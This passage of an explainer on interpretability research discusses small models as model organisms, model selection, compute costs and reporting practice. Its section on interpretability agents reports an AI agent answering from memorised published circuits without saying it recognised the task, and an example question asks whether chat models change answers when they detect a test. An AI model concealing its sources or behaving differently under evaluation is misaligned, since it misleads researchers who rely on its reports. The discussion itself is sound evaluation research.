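Other defenders of basic research do not argue for small models in particular. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to Nanda, originally said that Galileo had no practical reason to turn his telescope to the sky. Bau revised the passage after a reader objected that Galileo hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau's defense of curiosity applies to models of any size.

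The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks for more pragmatic work "on the margin" and accepts that part of the field should do basic science. It also argues that most insights about today's models matter mainly because they show which methods work. That is a reason to try a new method first on a small model with a known mechanism, where a wrong explanation is easier to catch. But a method that succeeds there may still fail on a 70-billion-parameter model, so the researcher has to test it on one too.

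### Are small models like fruit flies?

Supporters of small models often compare them to laboratory animals. *Anchor function* (2024) cites the use of mice in diabetes research and recommends small, controlled experiments to groups with limited resources. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to guinea pigs and white mice, and claims that results from it transfer easily to most large language models because those models share its basic architecture.

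The comparison between GPT-2 and fruit flies works well for shared tools. GPT-2 researchers can draw on published circuits, code and sparse autoencoders, much as fruit-fly researchers can draw on a century of genetic maps and bred strains.

The comparison with model organisms in biology works less well for transfer, meaning whether findings about one model apply to another. Biologists expect some findings about flies to apply to people because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. GPT-2 and Llama have no common ancestor, and although they have similar designs and training objectives, the mixed results in larger models show that this does not make transfer easy.

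Fly researchers study many flies, but everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same network, so even a hundred papers about it describe only one network. The ten PolyPythias training runs at each model size are more like a laboratory strain of flies. But Trott argues that it is unclear which wider population of models such a sample represents. He points to a similar problem in cognitive science, which has relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

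Biologists use mice partly because they cannot do the same experiments on people, but a researcher with enough hardware can ablate heads in Llama 3.3 70B. The reasons to choose a small model are therefore practical, such as lower cost, known circuits, and the availability of training checkpoints and multiple random seeds.

### Five questions to ask in order

1. **Does the model show the behaviour reliably?** Test this on a few hundred varied prompts before looking inside. If a model gets 110 of 200 two-way choices right, it may be guessing, since chance alone gives 100 on average with a standard deviation of about 7. Start with the smallest model in a family and move up until the behaviour is clear.
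2. **Does the question need training data, checkpoints or seeds?** Questions about how a mechanism formed need at least one of these, which rules out Gemma, Llama and Qwen.
3. **Does the study need trained SAEs?** If the researcher can label examples, a linear probe may be enough.
4. **What fits the budget?** Count storage and computing time as well as the memory needed to load the model.
5. **Which second family will test the result?** Choose it before seeing the results, and make sure it supports the same experiment.

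These questions can lead to quite different models:

| | When does a model learn to close a bracket, and does this vary between runs? | Does a chat model detect that a prompt is a test, and does this change its answers? | Which training stage taught a reasoning model to check its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Try the finished small model first | Compare test-like and natural versions of each prompt | Count checks in its written reasoning |
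| Data, checkpoints or seeds | Checkpoints and seeds | None | Checkpoints from each stage, then data |
| SAEs | No | Probe first, then SAEs to look for unexpected cues | No |
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 0.3 GB per checkpoint | 54 GB | 14 GB per checkpoint |
| First model | Pythia-160M, ten runs | Gemma 3 27B | Olmo 3 7B |
| Second family | Stanford's GPT-2 replicas | Qwen3 32B | SmolLM 3B |

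It matters most to settle the second question before choosing a model. A researcher who chose Gemma for its SAEs and then asked about training stages would have to start again. Even with Olmo, the researcher would have to retrain the model to trace the checking to particular training examples.

### Storage and computing costs

Saving every checkpoint of a model takes two bytes per parameter per checkpoint. For Pythia-1.4B, this comes to

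$$2 \times 1.4\ \text{billion} \times 154 \approx 430\ \text{GB}.$$

All ten runs of Pythia-160M, each with a different seed, take about 500 GB in total, only slightly more than one run of the larger model. A researcher who deletes each checkpoint after measuring it needs far less disk space but still has to download them all.

Internal vectors can take up more space than the weights. Saving one residual-stream vector per layer for $n$ tokens takes $2Ldn$ bytes, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. For a million tokens:

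| Model | Layers | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 18 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 1.3 TB |

Many studies need only the last token of each prompt. For 10,000 prompts, that reduces the Llama figure to 13 GB.

Computing time grows even faster. Patching every head and MLP takes 156 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and 5,200 in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 64 heads per layer. Each Llama run also takes about 565 times as much arithmetic, so the whole search takes about 19,000 times as much. If the GPT-2 search took one second, the Llama search would take over five hours at the same number of operations per second. Gradient methods avoid most of these runs, but their estimates need checking.

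Small-model studies can be cheap. Trott's comparison of Pythia seeds covered 576 sets of weights and ran on a 2022 Mac laptop. Xun's probing and steering experiments on models up to 12B took about 240 hours on a machine with two A100 graphics cards, which would cost about $960 at $2 per card per hour.

### When an AI agent already knows the answer

A published circuit is a poor test of an AI agent that already knows the answer, as GPT-5's recall of the IOI circuit showed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 whose explanations of components from six published circuits often matched those of human researchers. But Claude, like GPT-5, could list the IOI heads and their roles from memory.

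Reading the agent's work would not have revealed the problem. Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. The team therefore mixed scrambled results into the agent's experiments:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled result}.$$

Accuracy fell substantially only when $\alpha$ was above 0.7. The drop shows that the agent used the evidence to some extent. Its steady performance at lower values is harder to interpret, because the agent could have relied on memory or picked out the real pattern despite the noise.

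The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but across 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against that label would lose marks for describing the head more accurately.

The team also proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The distance between heads $a$ and $b$ is

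$$\text{dist}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{D_{\text{attend}}} + \sqrt{D_{\text{write}}}\Big).$$

$D_{\text{attend}}$ is the change in predictions after swapping the weights that determine where the heads attend, and $D_{\text{write}}$ is the change after swapping the weights that determine what they write. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups in GPT-2's IOI circuit scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score measures whether heads belong together, not whether the agent described their job correctly.

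A simpler precaution is to renumber the heads within each layer, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. An agent that recites "head 9.9 is a name mover" will then usually be wrong. The agent could still remember which roles the circuit contains, so a new task or a network built to run a chosen algorithm is a better test.

### What to report

Model names are not precise enough for another researcher to repeat a study. EleutherAI replaced Pythia's public files in 2023, so "Pythia-1.4B, step 3,000" can refer to two different sets of weights. A paper should give the checkpoint's name and the commit identifier, which points to one fixed version of the files. It should also list a hash for each weight file so that others can spot errors like the duplicated Pythia-2.8B checkpoints.

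Researchers should report the model's seed, where known, and the seeds they used to choose prompts or train probes. Xun derived these seeds from the name of each test, so that repeating a test would produce the same random choices. Researchers should also report the numerical precision and the ablation method, since either can change the result.

Researchers can also decide in advance what would count as a successful replication. Before repeating the Pythia study on OLMo 2, Xun set a rule that testing fewer than three model sizes could provide "weak" support at most. Xun tested two sizes and reported weak support.

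A study's claims should cover only the models and prompts it tested. Xun's title, *Lagged Coupling: Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*, does not mention Pythia and sounds like a claim about neural networks in general. The finding that head 9.9 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small copies names in IOI prompts does not establish that language models have name-mover heads. Testing more models can justify a wider claim.
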